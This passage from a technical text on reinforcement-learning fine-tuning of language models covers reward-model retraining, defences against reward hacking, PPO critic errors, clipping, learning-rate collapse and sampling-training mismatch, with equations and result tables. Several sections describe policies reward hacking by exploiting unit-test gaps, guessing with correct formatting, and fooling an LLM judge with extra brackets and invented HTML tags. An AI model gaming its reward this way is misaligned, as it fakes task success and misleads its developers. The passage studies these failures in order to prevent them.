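The reward curve rises as long as an exploit works, and it can fall when someone corrects the reward. If 30% of responses earn a reward of 1 through a gap in the unit tests and would otherwise earn 0, closing the gap immediately lowers the mean reward by 0.3, even though the policy is no worse.

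Retraining a reward model has a more gradual effect. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, derive it for a simplified reward model that learns from numerical ratings of quality. One training step on a response changes its score by approximately

$$\Delta r \approx -\eta\,(r - v)\,\|\nabla_\phi r\|^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\phi$ stands for the reward model's weights. The more the model overrates a response, the more its score drops. Suppose the response scores 6, its true quality is 2, and $\eta\|\nabla_\phi r\|^2$ stays at 0.1. The score falls to 5.6 after one step and to 3.4 after ten. If 60% of the policy's responses use the same exploit, the mean score drops by about 1.6.

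A hack can also flatten the curve if it stops the policy from exploring. Suppose a correct answer earns one point and correct formatting earns another. A policy that writes a correctly formatted guess gets the formatting point every time, and the mean reward stalls near 1 out of 2. Correct answers become rarer as the policy guesses more often. The responses within most groups then get identical rewards, which leaves little training signal to move the policy back toward solving the problem.

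Ackermann and colleagues observed a mild version of this on grade-school mathematics problems, with one reward for formatting and another for correctness. Without any restraint, a 0.5-billion-parameter policy formatted its answers almost perfectly but solved only 52.1% of the problems, compared with 56.2% for a policy trained with the researchers' own method. In a separate run on harder mathematics, accuracy on the hardest fifth of the questions rose from 11.7% to 15.2% in the first 250 steps, then fell to 14.3% by step 1,000, while accuracy on the easiest fifth rose slightly. Both runs used an answer checker. The researchers did not measure exploration directly, so the evidence shows easy rewards crowding out harder ones but does not establish the cause.

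### Retraining on the policy's own responses

In iterative RLHF, developers repeatedly collect new comparisons of the current policy's responses and retrain the reward model on them. Gao and colleagues use their formula to estimate the benefit. If $k$ rounds each cover an equal share of the distance $d$, the final quality is

$$R = d\,(a - b\log d + b\log k)$$

With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$, two rounds raise the quality at 20 nats from 1.8 to 3.0. This estimate assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same and that the distances of the rounds add up. The researchers did not test it, and it can't hold for arbitrarily many short rounds.

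Gauthier and colleagues argue that retraining can also make hacking worse. The policy concentrates on responses that the reward model overrates, so the new comparisons come mostly from those responses, and retraining on such narrow data can reinforce the reward model's errors. In their simulation, a policy first approached the best possible action and then drifted away, although every new label was correct. This failure was most likely when the reward model was too small to represent true quality. A larger reward model helped substantially, so its size is worth considering before changing the training algorithm.

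Gauthier and colleagues propose correcting each score for the way retraining the reward model will change it. In its exact mathematical form, the correction favours any response that would lead the retrained reward model to give the policy higher scores, even if the response is no better. The practical version considers only how a response's own score changed between two successive versions of the reward model. If the score fell from 6 to 5 in the last retraining, the method treats it as still too high and lowers it further.

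The experiment testing this method used a one-billion-parameter Llama policy and a small reward model, and retrained only the reward model's last layer. Another language model supplied the preferences. At each step, the policy generated eight responses and was then fine-tuned on the one with the highest corrected score. On 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, the corrected policy won 242 comparisons against ordinary iterative training and lost 201, with 374 ties. A version that used the true preferences to compute the correction won 440 and lost 256, but in practice those preferences aren't available for new responses. Because the experiment did not use policy gradients, it is weak evidence that the correction would help with PPO or GRPO.

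### Defences that change the policy update

Gradient regularisation discourages the policy from settling where a small change in its weights would change the reward a lot. It subtracts a multiple of the squared size of the policy gradient:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}[r] - \gamma\,\|\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[r]\|^2$$

Ackermann and colleagues argue that hacks are often narrow peaks in the reward. For example, a judge may wrongly give a high score to text with an unusual pattern of brackets, but a low score to nearly identical text without it. True quality should change more smoothly, so a policy's high score is more likely to reflect true quality if it lies on a broad plateau. Their proof assumes continuous actions, which language models don't have. To estimate the extra term, the code computes the gradient a second time at slightly shifted weights. This lengthened each update from 60 to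 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds spent generating responses.

The table shows win rates against reference responses for the instruction-following task and accuracy for mathematics, all in percent.

| Reward and policy size | Before training | No restraint | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model, 0.5B | 12.8 | 12.8 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
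| Learned reward model, 1.5B | 20.6 | 21.7 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
| Learned reward model, 3B | 26.3 | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| Language model as judge, 0.5B | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Language model as judge, 1.5B | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |
| Answer checker, 0.5B | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Answer checker, 1.5B | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |

The gain was largest when a language model was the judge. Without restraint, the policies learned to mislead the judge by adding extra brackets and invented HTML tags, and the larger policy lost almost all its ability to solve the problems. The size of the gradient increased as this hacking began, so it is a useful warning sign. However, it would not reveal a hack that works equally well across many similar responses, because the reward is also flat across those responses.

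Repeatedly refreshing the reference model is equivalent in theory to lowering $\beta$, as shown earlier, but in the same study no value of $\beta$ matched the refreshes on Reddit summaries. They raised the win rate of the one-billion-parameter Pythia policy from 62.2% to 78.1%. Ackermann and colleagues offer a new explanation for this benefit. They saw the gradient shrink and the reward model become more accurate towards the end of each round, and suggest that each refresh therefore gives the next round a better starting point. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy gained nothing, with a win rate of 82.0% with refreshes and 82.5% without.

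Ono and colleagues look at the sign of each advantage. If the reward model's error turns a negative advantage positive, training reinforces a response it should discourage. Their method asks how little the reward model's last layer would have to change to flip the sign. That layer multiplies a list of features $h$ by weights, so the smallest such change is

$$\Delta = \frac{|A|}{\|h - \bar h\|}$$

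where $\bar h$ is the average of $h$ over the group. The method multiplies each advantage by $1 - \epsilon/\Delta$. Suppose two responses both have an advantage of 0.5 and $\epsilon$ is 0.2. If the features of one are at a distance of 1 from the average, $\Delta$ is 0.5 and its advantage shrinks to 0.3. If those of the other are at a distance of 5, $\Delta$ is 0.1 and its advantage becomes −0.5, so training now discourages it. The code sets $\epsilon$ separately for each batch, and in the Pythia-1B runs it reversed the advantages of 40% of the responses.

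The next table shows win rates in percent against reference responses, as judged by the gold model. The other defences compared were an ensemble of three reward models, a modified way of training the reward model, and a method that lowers rewards where the reward model is uncertain.

| Policy and task | Before training | Dr. GRPO | Best rival defence | Sign-based weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
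| Pythia 1B, summaries | 15.7 | 21.0 | 47.0 | 60.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, summaries | 27.3 | 66.9 | 78.3 | 66.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 25.2 | 63.6 | 69.1 | 72.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, summaries | 35.6 | 89.9 | 90.0 | 91.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, instructions | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, instructions | 47.9 | 42.3 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

On the instruction task, ordinary training made both policies worse than their starting point, and sign-based weighting prevented this. It didn't help the 1.5-billion-parameter policy on summaries, and its lead with the three-billion-parameter policy is within the noise. The ensemble did badly with Pythia 1B, at 6.1%. Ono and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a policy can still exploit errors that all members of an ensemble share. Their own method doesn't replace the KL penalty, because at $\beta = 0.001$ quality collapsed both with and without the method.

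The size of these gains depends heavily on the baseline. In Ono and colleagues' study, Dr. GRPO with a KL penalty reached only 21.0% with Pythia 1B. Ackermann and colleagues tuned $\beta$ carefully and reached 62.2% with the same kind of policy, task and gold model, slightly above the sign-based method's 60.0%. The two studies trained their reward models separately, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Ono and colleagues report results for $\beta$ between 0.001 and 0.01, and a stronger penalty might have closed much of the gap. Developers who see hacking should therefore tune the KL penalty against an independent measure of quality before they adopt a more complicated defence.

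## Critic errors and oversized policy updates

Training can make the policy worse even when every score is right. PPO uses the critic's predictions to turn scores into advantages, so a wrong prediction can discourage a good response. Even with correct advantages, an update that is too large can damage abilities the policy already had. GRPO has no critic, so it avoids critic errors, but its updates can still be too large.

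Suppose the policy's responses to a prompt get an average reward of 2, and one of them gets 3. If the critic predicts 2, that response has an advantage of +1. If the critic predicts 4, the advantage is −1, and the update makes a better-than-average response less likely.

A critic error that is the same for every response to a prompt does limited harm. If the critic predicts 4, a response that earns 1 gets an advantage of −3 and one that earns 3 gets −1, so training still discourages the worse response more. The error makes the gradient noisier when there are few samples, but it averages out over many, as it does for any baseline that doesn't depend on the sampled token. Errors that change along a response can do more harm, because PPO's usual advantage estimate also uses the critic's predictions for later tokens.

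### How PPO spreads one reward over many tokens

Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) starts from the change in the critic's prediction after each token:

$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

$V(s_t)$ is the reward the critic still expects at position $t$, and $r_t$ is the reward at that token. GAE adds up these changes from token $t$ to the end of the response, $n$ tokens later, and gives later ones less weight:

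$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l=0}^{n} \lambda^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

The parameter $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. If the only reward is a score $r$ on the last token, collecting the terms gives

$$\hat{A}_t = \lambda^n r + (1-\lambda)\sum_{l=1}^{n} \lambda^{l-1}\, V(s_{t+l}) - V(s_t)$$

With $\lambda = 1$, this is $r - V(s_t)$. With the common setting of $\lambda = 0.95$, the reward's direct weight at a token 100 positions earlier is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.006. The critic's predictions for later tokens make up the other 99.4%, and nearly two thirds of the total weight falls on the next 20 tokens.

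A small weight on the reward is fine if the critic is accurate. When the policy makes a mistake in a proof, a good critic lowers its prediction immediately, so the mistaken token gets a negative advantage without waiting for the final score. A lower $\lambda$ then reduces noise from everything after that token. If the critic is wrong, training fits the policy to the critic's errors instead of the reward.

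The critic learns from the first two terms of the same formula. At $\lambda = 0.95$, the critic's training target 100 tokens before the end of a response therefore consists almost entirely of its own predictions. In a response of several thousand tokens, information about the reward takes many updates to propagate back to the early positions.

### Starting the critic from the reward model

RLHF code commonly initialises the critic as a copy of the reward model. Huang and colleagues did this, and cite earlier work in which it improved the policy's first gradients and reduced drift. However, the critic should predict the final reward from every position, while the reward model learns to score only finished responses. The reward model's outputs at earlier tokens are mostly negative.

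Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, show how the copy can fail on long responses. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on competition mathematics, with a checker that gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Under ordinary PPO, validation accuracy fell from the start of training and responses became much shorter, although the checker did not reward short ones. The critic's predictions were too low early in the response and rose as the response neared completion. Each rise increased the latest token's advantage, so earlier tokens got higher advantages.

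This can shorten responses. Suppose the critic's prediction rises by 0.01 per token, from −6 at the start to 0 at token 600. With $\lambda = 0.95$, a token in the middle gets an advantage of about $0.01/0.05 = 0.2$ for continuing. If the policy instead stops at token 300, where the prediction is −3, and receives a reward of −1 for a wrong answer, the EOS token gets an advantage of $-1 - (-3) = 2$, ten times the advantage of continuing. Yuan and colleagues measured the link between position and advantage but did not analyze the EOS token separately.

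They made two changes. Value pretraining freezes the policy and trains the critic on the policy's responses with $\lambda = 1$ before PPO begins. Decoupled GAE keeps $\lambda = 1$ for the critic's targets during PPO but uses a lower $\lambda$ for the policy's advantages. The table shows accuracy on AIME problems with a context limit of 8,000 tokens.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| PPO | 5.6% |
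| GRPO | 35.8% |
| PPO with value pretraining only | 29.4% |
| PPO with both changes | 41.9% |

With a limit of 16,000 tokens, PPO with both changes reached 48.8% and GRPO reached 38.9%. The paper's headline gain, from 5.6 to 49.0, is between runs with different token limits.

The evidence is stronger for the initialisation problem than for the fading reward signal. Response length stopped collapsing once the critic was pretrained, although the results include no run that removes only pretraining. The pretraining-only row matches a run that used $\lambda = 1$ for both the critic and the policy on three of four benchmark figures, so it probably measures the harm from noisy policy advantages, not the harm from training the critic with $\lambda = 0.95$. With the critic's $\lambda$ fixed at 1, accuracy was 34.3% when the policy's $\lambda$ was 0.9, 41.3% at 0.95, 41.9% at 0.99 and 29.4% at 1.

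Yuan and colleagues also argue that an arbitrary critic adds no bias to the policy gradient, but this is true only at $\lambda = 1$. At lower values, the critic's predictions for later tokens stay in the estimate, which is how the copied critic harmed training.

Starting the critic as a copy of the reward model is a reasonable default when responses are short and the same model supplies the reward. Huang and colleagues' summaries had at most 53 tokens, so the final reward still had a weight of about 0.07 at the first token. The critic also started on the right scale for the last token. When responses run to thousands of tokens, or a checker supplies the reward, developers should first pretrain the critic on the frozen policy's responses. The amount of pretraining affects accuracy. In one comparison, accuracy after 100 steps of PPO was 20.6% with 50 steps of pretraining, 30.1% with 100 and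 25.1% with 150. Yuan and colleagues suspect overfitting with 150 steps.

### Checking the critic

Before the first policy update, developers can plot the critic's average prediction at each token position. This average should equal the average final reward of the responses that reach that position. If the predictions start strongly negative and rise steeply towards the true mean, the critic has the problem that Yuan and colleagues found.

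During training, the usual measure is explained variance:

$$\mathrm{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(R - V)}{\mathrm{Var}(R)}$$

where $R$ is the reward that actually followed. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means that the critic does no better than a constant, and a negative value means that it does worse. Explained variance should rise during pretraining and stay above zero afterwards. (Yuan and colleagues write that it should become low, which must be a slip.)

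Explained variance can overstate the critic's accuracy. Adding 5 to every prediction leaves it unchanged. If the code computes $R$ with $\lambda = 0.95$, $R$ consists mostly of the critic's own predictions, so $R$ should be the actual return instead. Low explained variance can also be harmless. For example, if the policy solves every prompt half the time, no critic can predict the outcome from the prompt alone.

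### What clipping leaves unlimited

PPO's clip removes the gradient that would push a token's probability ratio further outside the clip range, but it doesn't limit how far a single step can move the ratio. On the first gradient step after sampling, every ratio is 1 and the clip has no effect. If that step raises the probability of a token with a positive advantage from 0.10 to 0.40, its ratio becomes 4. The clip then sets that token's gradient to zero, but this doesn't bring the probability back down.

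Updates to other tokens can still change a clipped token's probability, and the clipping limits reset with each batch. When a token has a negative advantage and its ratio has risen above 1, PPO uses the unclipped term, so the token's gradient grows in proportion to the ratio and is 50 times larger at a ratio of 50 than at 1.

Gradient-norm clipping is a separate safeguard that shrinks the whole gradient when its length exceeds a limit, often 1.0. It matters even with Adam, which adjusts to the usual size of the gradient but not to a sudden spike. Suppose a weight's gradient is always 1 except for a single value of 100. With Adam's default settings, the next update is about three times the normal size, and momentum carries the spike's effect into later updates. In total, the spike moves the weight about as far as 30 ordinary updates.

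### Learning rates that stay high

A learning rate that works early in a run may be too high later. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) trained Qwen-3 8B on mathematics with a constant learning rate. Reward peaked near step 200 and fell almost to zero by step 280. The collapse did not occur with a schedule that raised the rate gradually and then lowered it along a cosine curve to 15% of its peak. The paper attributes the collapse to large late updates combined with sparse rewards and a batch size of 64.

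The comparison changed only the schedule, but it doesn't show that the decay itself mattered, because the learning rate under such a schedule averages a little under 60% of its peak. A constant rate at that level might also have been stable, and would be a useful control.

Verma reports a longer sequence of failures from training Qwen3-14B with GRPO to fix bugs in real code repositories. The reward came from the repositories' tests. From the fourth run on, the model also received extra rewards for activity such as running commands.

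| Run | Main changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plain GRPO | Entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 in 30 steps, and outputs shrank to about four tokens |
| 2 | Clip-Cov and a KL penalty | Entropy oscillated, but the run survived |
| 3 | Stronger versions of both, new learning rate | Stable entropy, falling reward |
| 4 | New loss averaging, extra rewards | First stable reward, then overfitting |
| 5 | About 280 to 300 tasks, constant learning rate | Sudden collapse |
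| 6 | Cosine decay and four other changes | Stable to step 146, but no improvement |

Verma attributes the fifth run's collapse to a learning rate that stayed at its peak while entropy fell. The book's catalogue of failures describes this pattern as about 80 stable steps followed by a sudden fall, but its tables show the fifth run collapsing at steps 18 to 22. The sixth run used a cosine schedule and didn't collapse, but it also had a lower learning rate, stronger Clip-Cov, a stronger KL penalty and a limit of ten turns, so we can't tell whether the schedule prevented a collapse. The sixth run's mean reward still didn't rise. It was 0.196 at step 16 and 0.181 at step 146, and only about 5% of attempts passed any test.

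A similar reward curve can have a different cause. In *LEGO-RL* (2026), a coding agent's training reward fell from 0.351 to 0.050 over 29 steps. The agent had started writing shell commands in its prose instead of calling the tool that would run them. This behavior is visible in the outputs but not in the learning-rate schedule, and the outputs don't show which updates caused it.

Developers can test whether step size caused the fall by returning to an earlier checkpoint, restoring the optimiser's state, halving the learning rate and running twice as many steps. If the run doesn't collapse, the smaller steps probably helped. If it still collapses after about twice as many steps, the policy is moving in the same harmful direction, and developers can look for the cause in the reward or the data. They need to repeat the test with several seeds, because some collapses don't recur even under identical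 settings.

### Repeated passes and old samples

Each extra pass over a batch moves the policy further from the one that generated the responses. Huang and colleagues made four passes over each batch. Responses also come from an older policy when developers save time by generating the next batch while the policy is still training on the last one.

PPO's ratio corrects only part of the resulting error. It adjusts for the change in each token's probability given the text before it, but not for the change in the probability of that earlier text. If every token in a 1,000-token response has become 0.5% less likely, each ratio is 0.995, well inside the clipping limits. The policy is now about 150 times less likely to write the whole response, but the update still weights it as if it were typical of the policy's output.

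If the samples are even older, many probability ratios are outside the clipping limits before the first gradient step. Tokens whose probabilities have already moved past a limit in the direction their advantage favors then contribute no gradient, so the policy learns from a shrinking and unrepresentative part of the batch.

There is little direct evidence on how much delay is safe. Shah and colleagues' delayed runs, described earlier, needed a KL penalty to stay stable. *ProofVerifier* (2026) trained on samples one step old so that a slow language-model judge wouldn't hold up the run. Training occasionally collapsed, with a sudden drop in accuracy and a sharp change in length, but the paper does not attribute this to the delay. Just before a collapse, the reasoning often looked odd while the final verdict was still correct, so a reward based on the verdict alone would not have shown the warning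 sign.

### Reading the update metrics

| Measurement | Expected behaviour | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Probability ratio | 1 on the first step with fresh samples, with a mean near 1 afterwards | Extreme values that grow during the run |
| Clip fraction, the share of tokens outside the limits | Zero on the first step, then small and steady | A lasting rise, especially towards 1 |
| Gradient norm before clipping | Varies around a steady level | Spikes or a lasting rise |

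The mean ratio is a weak warning sign because its expected value is exactly 1, however much the update changed the policy. Tokens that became more likely offset those that became less likely. The largest and smallest ratios are more useful.

If ratios differ from 1 before any update, dropout may be switched on. Dropout disables random parts of the network, so two calculations of the same token's probability give different results. Huang and colleagues turn it off for this reason. Old samples and differences between the sampling and training engines also move ratios away from 1.

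The clip fraction can be low even when updates are large. If the code makes only one update per batch, the clip fraction is always zero, however large that update is. The clipping limits also have to suit the type of ratio. Some methods use one ratio for a whole response, the geometric mean of its token ratios. If 10 of 1,000 tokens double in probability and the rest don't change, that ratio is only 1.007. Verma recommends limits of about 0.0003 to 0.0004 for these methods, because the usual 0.2 would almost never take effect.

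Verma prefers a whole-response ratio for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks. An update can change which subnetworks process a token and so abruptly change that token's probability. In the failures Verma describes, the clip fraction rose towards 1 and the gradients became undefined within 50 steps.

### When the network stops telling inputs apart

PPO's clip relies on updates for one input having little effect on others. Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024), in *No Representation, No Trust*, show what can happen when this fails. They trained PPO on six Atari games and four simulated robot tasks and measured the rank of the policy's last hidden layer. Rank here is the number of independent directions needed to capture 99% of the variation in the layer's activity, so a low rank means that the network represents different inputs in nearly the same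 way.

A simplified version of their example has two inputs, $x$ and $y$, and two actions. The network represents each input by a single number, 1 for $x$ and 3 for $y$, so any update moves the logit gap between the actions three times as far for $y$ as for $x$. The first action has a positive advantage and starts with a probability of 0.5 on both inputs. Clipping stops gradients from $y$ when this probability reaches 0.6 on $y$, but it is still below 0.6 on $x$. Further updates on $x$ raise the probability on both inputs, and by the time it reaches 0.6 on $x$, it has reached 0.77 on $y$. The ratio for $y$ is then 1.54, far above the limit of 1.2.

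In the experiments, the policy's rank fell in five of the six games, and performance collapsed in three of them and in three of the four robot tasks. More passes over each batch brought the collapse sooner, but it also occurred with fewer passes if training lasted long enough. Ratios went furthest beyond the clipping limits when the policy's rank was very low. The critic's rank could still be high at that point, so a high critic rank did not prevent the policy from deteriorating. The policy also lost the ability to learn new targets, which made recovery unlikely.

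Moalla and colleagues reduced the problem by penalising changes in the hidden layer's inputs between the sampling policy and the updated one. The penalty raised the rank, kept ratios closer to the limits and prevented collapse in two games where it had been severe. Sharing layers between the policy and the critic helped when rewards were frequent but hurt when they were rare.

These results don't establish that language models fail in the same way. The networks were small, had no normalisation layers and started from random weights, whereas RLHF starts from a large pretrained Transformer. Language models do share weights across contexts, so updates on one token can push another past its limit, but this doesn't show that the models' rank also collapses.

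In the games, the collapsed policy had high entropy and gave nearly the same action probabilities for every input. Developers can look for this in a language model by comparing the last hidden layer's rank on a fixed set of texts across checkpoints, and by checking whether unrelated texts start to produce similar next-token probabilities. Verma's first run doesn't fit this pattern, because its entropy fell almost to zero.

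## Different token probabilities in sampling and training

Large training runs usually use two programs to run the policy. A sampling engine such as vLLM or SGLang generates the responses as fast as possible, and a training engine such as FSDP or Megatron computes the gradients. Both load the same weights, but they give slightly different probabilities to the same token in the same text. Because of this training-inference mismatch, the responses come from a slightly different policy from the one the optimiser updates, even when they are sampled with the current weights.

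### Why the engines disagree

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change a sum. BF16, a common number format for training, keeps eight significant binary digits, so between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 has the same result. Adding the two ones first and then adding their sum to 256 gives 258.

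The engines add numbers in different orders because they use different kernels, the small GPU programs that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication. A kernel splits long sums into pieces, and the split can depend on the batch size, so even a single engine can give a token different probabilities depending on what else is in the batch. The training engine also processes a whole response in parallel, whereas the sampling engine works token by token. *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds that sampling engines often store intermediate results in 8-bit formats, which round more coarsely.

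The sampling and training engines give most tokens nearly the same probability. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) traces one sentence that Qwen3-8B wrote about a competition problem. The log-probabilities nearly agreed at most positions, but after "The problem states", the sampling engine gave "that" a higher probability than a colon and a new line, while the training engine did the reverse. In a training run with a smaller Qwen3 model, the average gap in log-probability was small, but the largest gap in a batch could reach about 1.0, a factor of 2.7 in probability.

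### Expert routing

Mixture-of-experts models have larger gaps because a rounding error can change which subnetworks, or experts, process a token. Each layer uses the experts with the highest routing scores, so the engines can use different experts when two scores are almost equal. The difference then affects every later layer.

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), a different team from *DAPO*'s, measured this effect in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*. They compared the log-probabilities that two engines gave to the most likely next tokens at 6,000 positions in generated text.

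| Gap in log-probability | Dense model, 14B | Mixture-of-experts model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 0.079 | 0.336 |
| Share of gaps larger than 0.5 | 0.003% | 9.87% |
| Largest gap | 1.00 | 10.47 |

The engines chose different experts in an average of 3.7 of the mixture-of-experts model's 24 layers, and agreed in all 24 at only 8% of positions. Gaps were wider where the engines disagreed in more layers. But even where they agreed in every layer, the standard deviation was 0.240, three times that of the dense model. Yu and colleagues suggest that routing differences earlier in the text may explain the rest. They did not force both engines to use the same experts, so their data show that routing and mismatch are associated, but not how much of the mismatch routing causes.

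### How small gaps add up

As with old samples, small differences between token probabilities multiply over a response. If the sampling engine's log-probability is 0.002 higher than the training engine's at each of 1,000 tokens, the two probabilities of the whole response differ by a factor of

$$\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{sample}}(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{train}}(y)} = e^{1000 \times 0.002} = e^2 \approx 7.4$$

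If the gaps had random signs, they would mostly cancel, and the two probabilities would typically differ by only about 6%.

The gaps do not cancel completely on sampled text, because the sampling engine picks a token more often when it overestimates the token's probability. Suppose the training engine gives a token a probability of 0.010, and the sampling engine gives it 0.012 in half of all contexts and 0.008 in the other half. The sampling engine's errors average zero over all contexts, but 60% of the token's appearances come from the contexts with the higher probability. Averaged over all its appearances, the token's log-probability is therefore 0.02 higher in the sampling engine than in the training engine. In general, the expected gap on sampled tokens is the KL divergence between the two engines' distributions, which is never negative.

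The log-probabilities computed in sampling and training can differ most for rare tokens. Li and colleagues prove that if the logits differ by at most $\epsilon$, the log-probability of a token with probability $p$ differs by at most about $2\epsilon(1-p)$. This limit is $0.02\epsilon$ at $p = 0.99$ and almost $2\epsilon$ at $p = 0.01$.

The mismatch also lowers the measured drift from the reference model. The estimator $k_1$ uses the training engine's probabilities for tokens that the sampling engine chose, so its average is

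$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{sample}}\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{sample}}\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{train}})$$

An average gap of 0.002 nats per token over 1,000 tokens makes the second term 2 nats. If the first term is 1.5 nats, the logged divergence is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 nats.

A large probability difference on a single token can also harm training. *LongCat-Next* (2026), Meituan's report on a model for text, images and audio, describes tokens with a probability above 0.4 in the sampling engine and about 0.01 in the training engine. Elsewhere in the same responses, the probabilities differed by only about 0.001. The mismatched tokens were usually noise, and the text after them was unreliable. When training reinforced some of this text, noise became more likely in the next batch. Entropy, gradient norm and the mismatch between the engines rose together, and the reward eventually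 fell.

### The zero-mismatch experiment

A collapse that coincides with growing mismatch might have another cause. To test this, *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* introduces VeXact, a sampling engine whose token probabilities match the training engine's bit for bit. It uses the same model code and kernels as the training engine, and the kernels add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. This slows generation, but the rest of the training setup can stay the same.

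The first experiment used REINFORCE, the plain policy gradient without PPO's ratio or clipping, with one update per batch. The policy was Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, and the reward came from checking its answers to mathematics problems. With vLLM as the sampling engine, reward rose at first but began to fall after step 280. The training reward dropped from 0.574 to 0.255, and the reward on AIME 2024 problems dropped from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, both kept rising, the training reward to 0.753 and the AIME 2024 reward to 0.534. Training a dense model with 1.7 billion parameters was also much more stable with VeXact.

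The researchers then trained the dense model with GRPO, making four updates per batch. PPO's ratio uses each token's probability at the time of sampling. Usually, either the training engine recomputes this probability from the old weights or the code reuses the value that the sampling engine recorded. With VeXact the two values are identical, and the training reward stayed around 0.93.

With vLLM, both options failed. When the training engine recomputed the probabilities, reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 in the first 650 steps. It partly recovered, then dropped again after step 1,610 and was near zero by step 1,665. When the code reused the sampling engine's probabilities, reward fell to about 0.4 but did not reach zero.

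The usual warning signs were unreliable. In the run with recomputed probabilities, the $k_1$ and $k_3$ estimates of the KL divergence between the old and updated policies stayed close to the VeXact values for the first 700 steps, although reward was already falling. The gradient norm spiked only later. With reused probabilities, both KL estimates rose noticeably, but the loss showed no matching spike.

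This is the strongest evidence that mismatch alone can cause a collapse, because the compared runs differed only in the sampling engine. With GRPO, the overall result was the same for two more seeds, a Llama model and a second dataset. All the tasks were mathematical. The mixture-of-experts result comes from one run with each engine, so its exact figures may not be typical.

### Why recomputing and reusing both fail

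Recomputing the probabilities in the training engine leaves the mismatch uncorrected. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.02 in the sampling engine and 0.01 in the training engine. It appears in the data twice as often as it would if the training engine had done the sampling. The recomputed ratio compares the training engine with itself, so it is exactly 1 on the first update and doesn't correct for the extra appearances. Checking that the ratio starts at 1 therefore won't detect the mismatch.

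The researchers measured how much the choice of probability changed each token's contribution to the loss. The change was larger for tokens with negative advantages, so it was a consistent bias, which can build up over many updates, whereas random noise would tend to average out.

Reusing the sampling engine's probabilities corrects for the extra appearances, but it interferes with clipping. The token in the example starts with a ratio of 0.5, which is outside the clipping limits, so if its advantage is negative, it contributes no gradient even before the first update.

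Neither choice of ratio can solve another problem. The optimiser changes the weights according to the training engine's calculation, but the sampling engine may respond differently to the new weights. To check this, the researchers trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and recalculated the log-probabilities of earlier tokens after each update. Over the first ten steps, the log-probabilities of 17.3% of the tokens moved against the sign of their advantage, compared with none when using VeXact.

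The check shows that the mismatch can reverse the effect of an update on individual tokens, but the 17.3% doesn't measure how much harm this does. One small update barely changes most log-probabilities, so rounding differences can reverse the sign of a change too small to matter. The figure of zero for VeXact is also surprising, because tokens share weights, so an update on one token should sometimes move another in the wrong direction even when the engines match exactly.

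### Importance weights and rejected responses

An importance weight corrects for the difference between the policy that produced the samples and the one that training updates. For each token, it is

$$w_t = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{train}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{sample}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

where both probabilities use the weights from the time of sampling. The token that appears twice as often as it should gets a weight of 0.5. The code multiplies the token's loss by this weight and keeps the recomputed ratio for the clip, so the clip responds only to real changes in the policy.

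Exact weights can make the gradient very noisy. A token with a probability of 0.001 in the sampling engine and 0.1 in the training engine has a weight of 100. Truncated importance sampling caps each weight, often at 2, while masked importance sampling sets weights above the cap to zero. Sequence-level versions apply either rule to the product of a response's token weights. Developers can also reject responses whose total mismatch is too large.

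In the zero-mismatch study, the best correction combined truncated weights with rejection, and its reward closely followed the VeXact curve. Rejection worked better when it was based only on the gap between the engines than when it also included how much the policy had changed since sampling. As written, the rejection rule sums the mismatch over all tokens, so it is stricter for longer responses and could remove useful long solutions.

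Yu and colleagues compared more remedies by training three mixture-of-experts models on GSM8K. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, on five mathematics benchmarks over three seeds.

| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.9 | 35.2 | 67.8 |
| No correction | 31.0 | 35.8 | 68.3 |
| Exact weights | 32.5 | 35.5 | 68.7 |
| Truncated weights | 31.4 | 36.0 | 69.1 |
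| Masking outside a fixed range (IcePop) | 34.2 | 36.7 | 69.0 |
| Truncated sequence weights | 32.3 | 36.0 | 69.0 |
| Whole-response ratio (GSPO) | 28.9 | 36.5 | 69.2 |
| FP16 number format | 31.0 | 36.1 | 68.5 |
| Calibrated weights | 34.8 | 37.2 | 69.9 |

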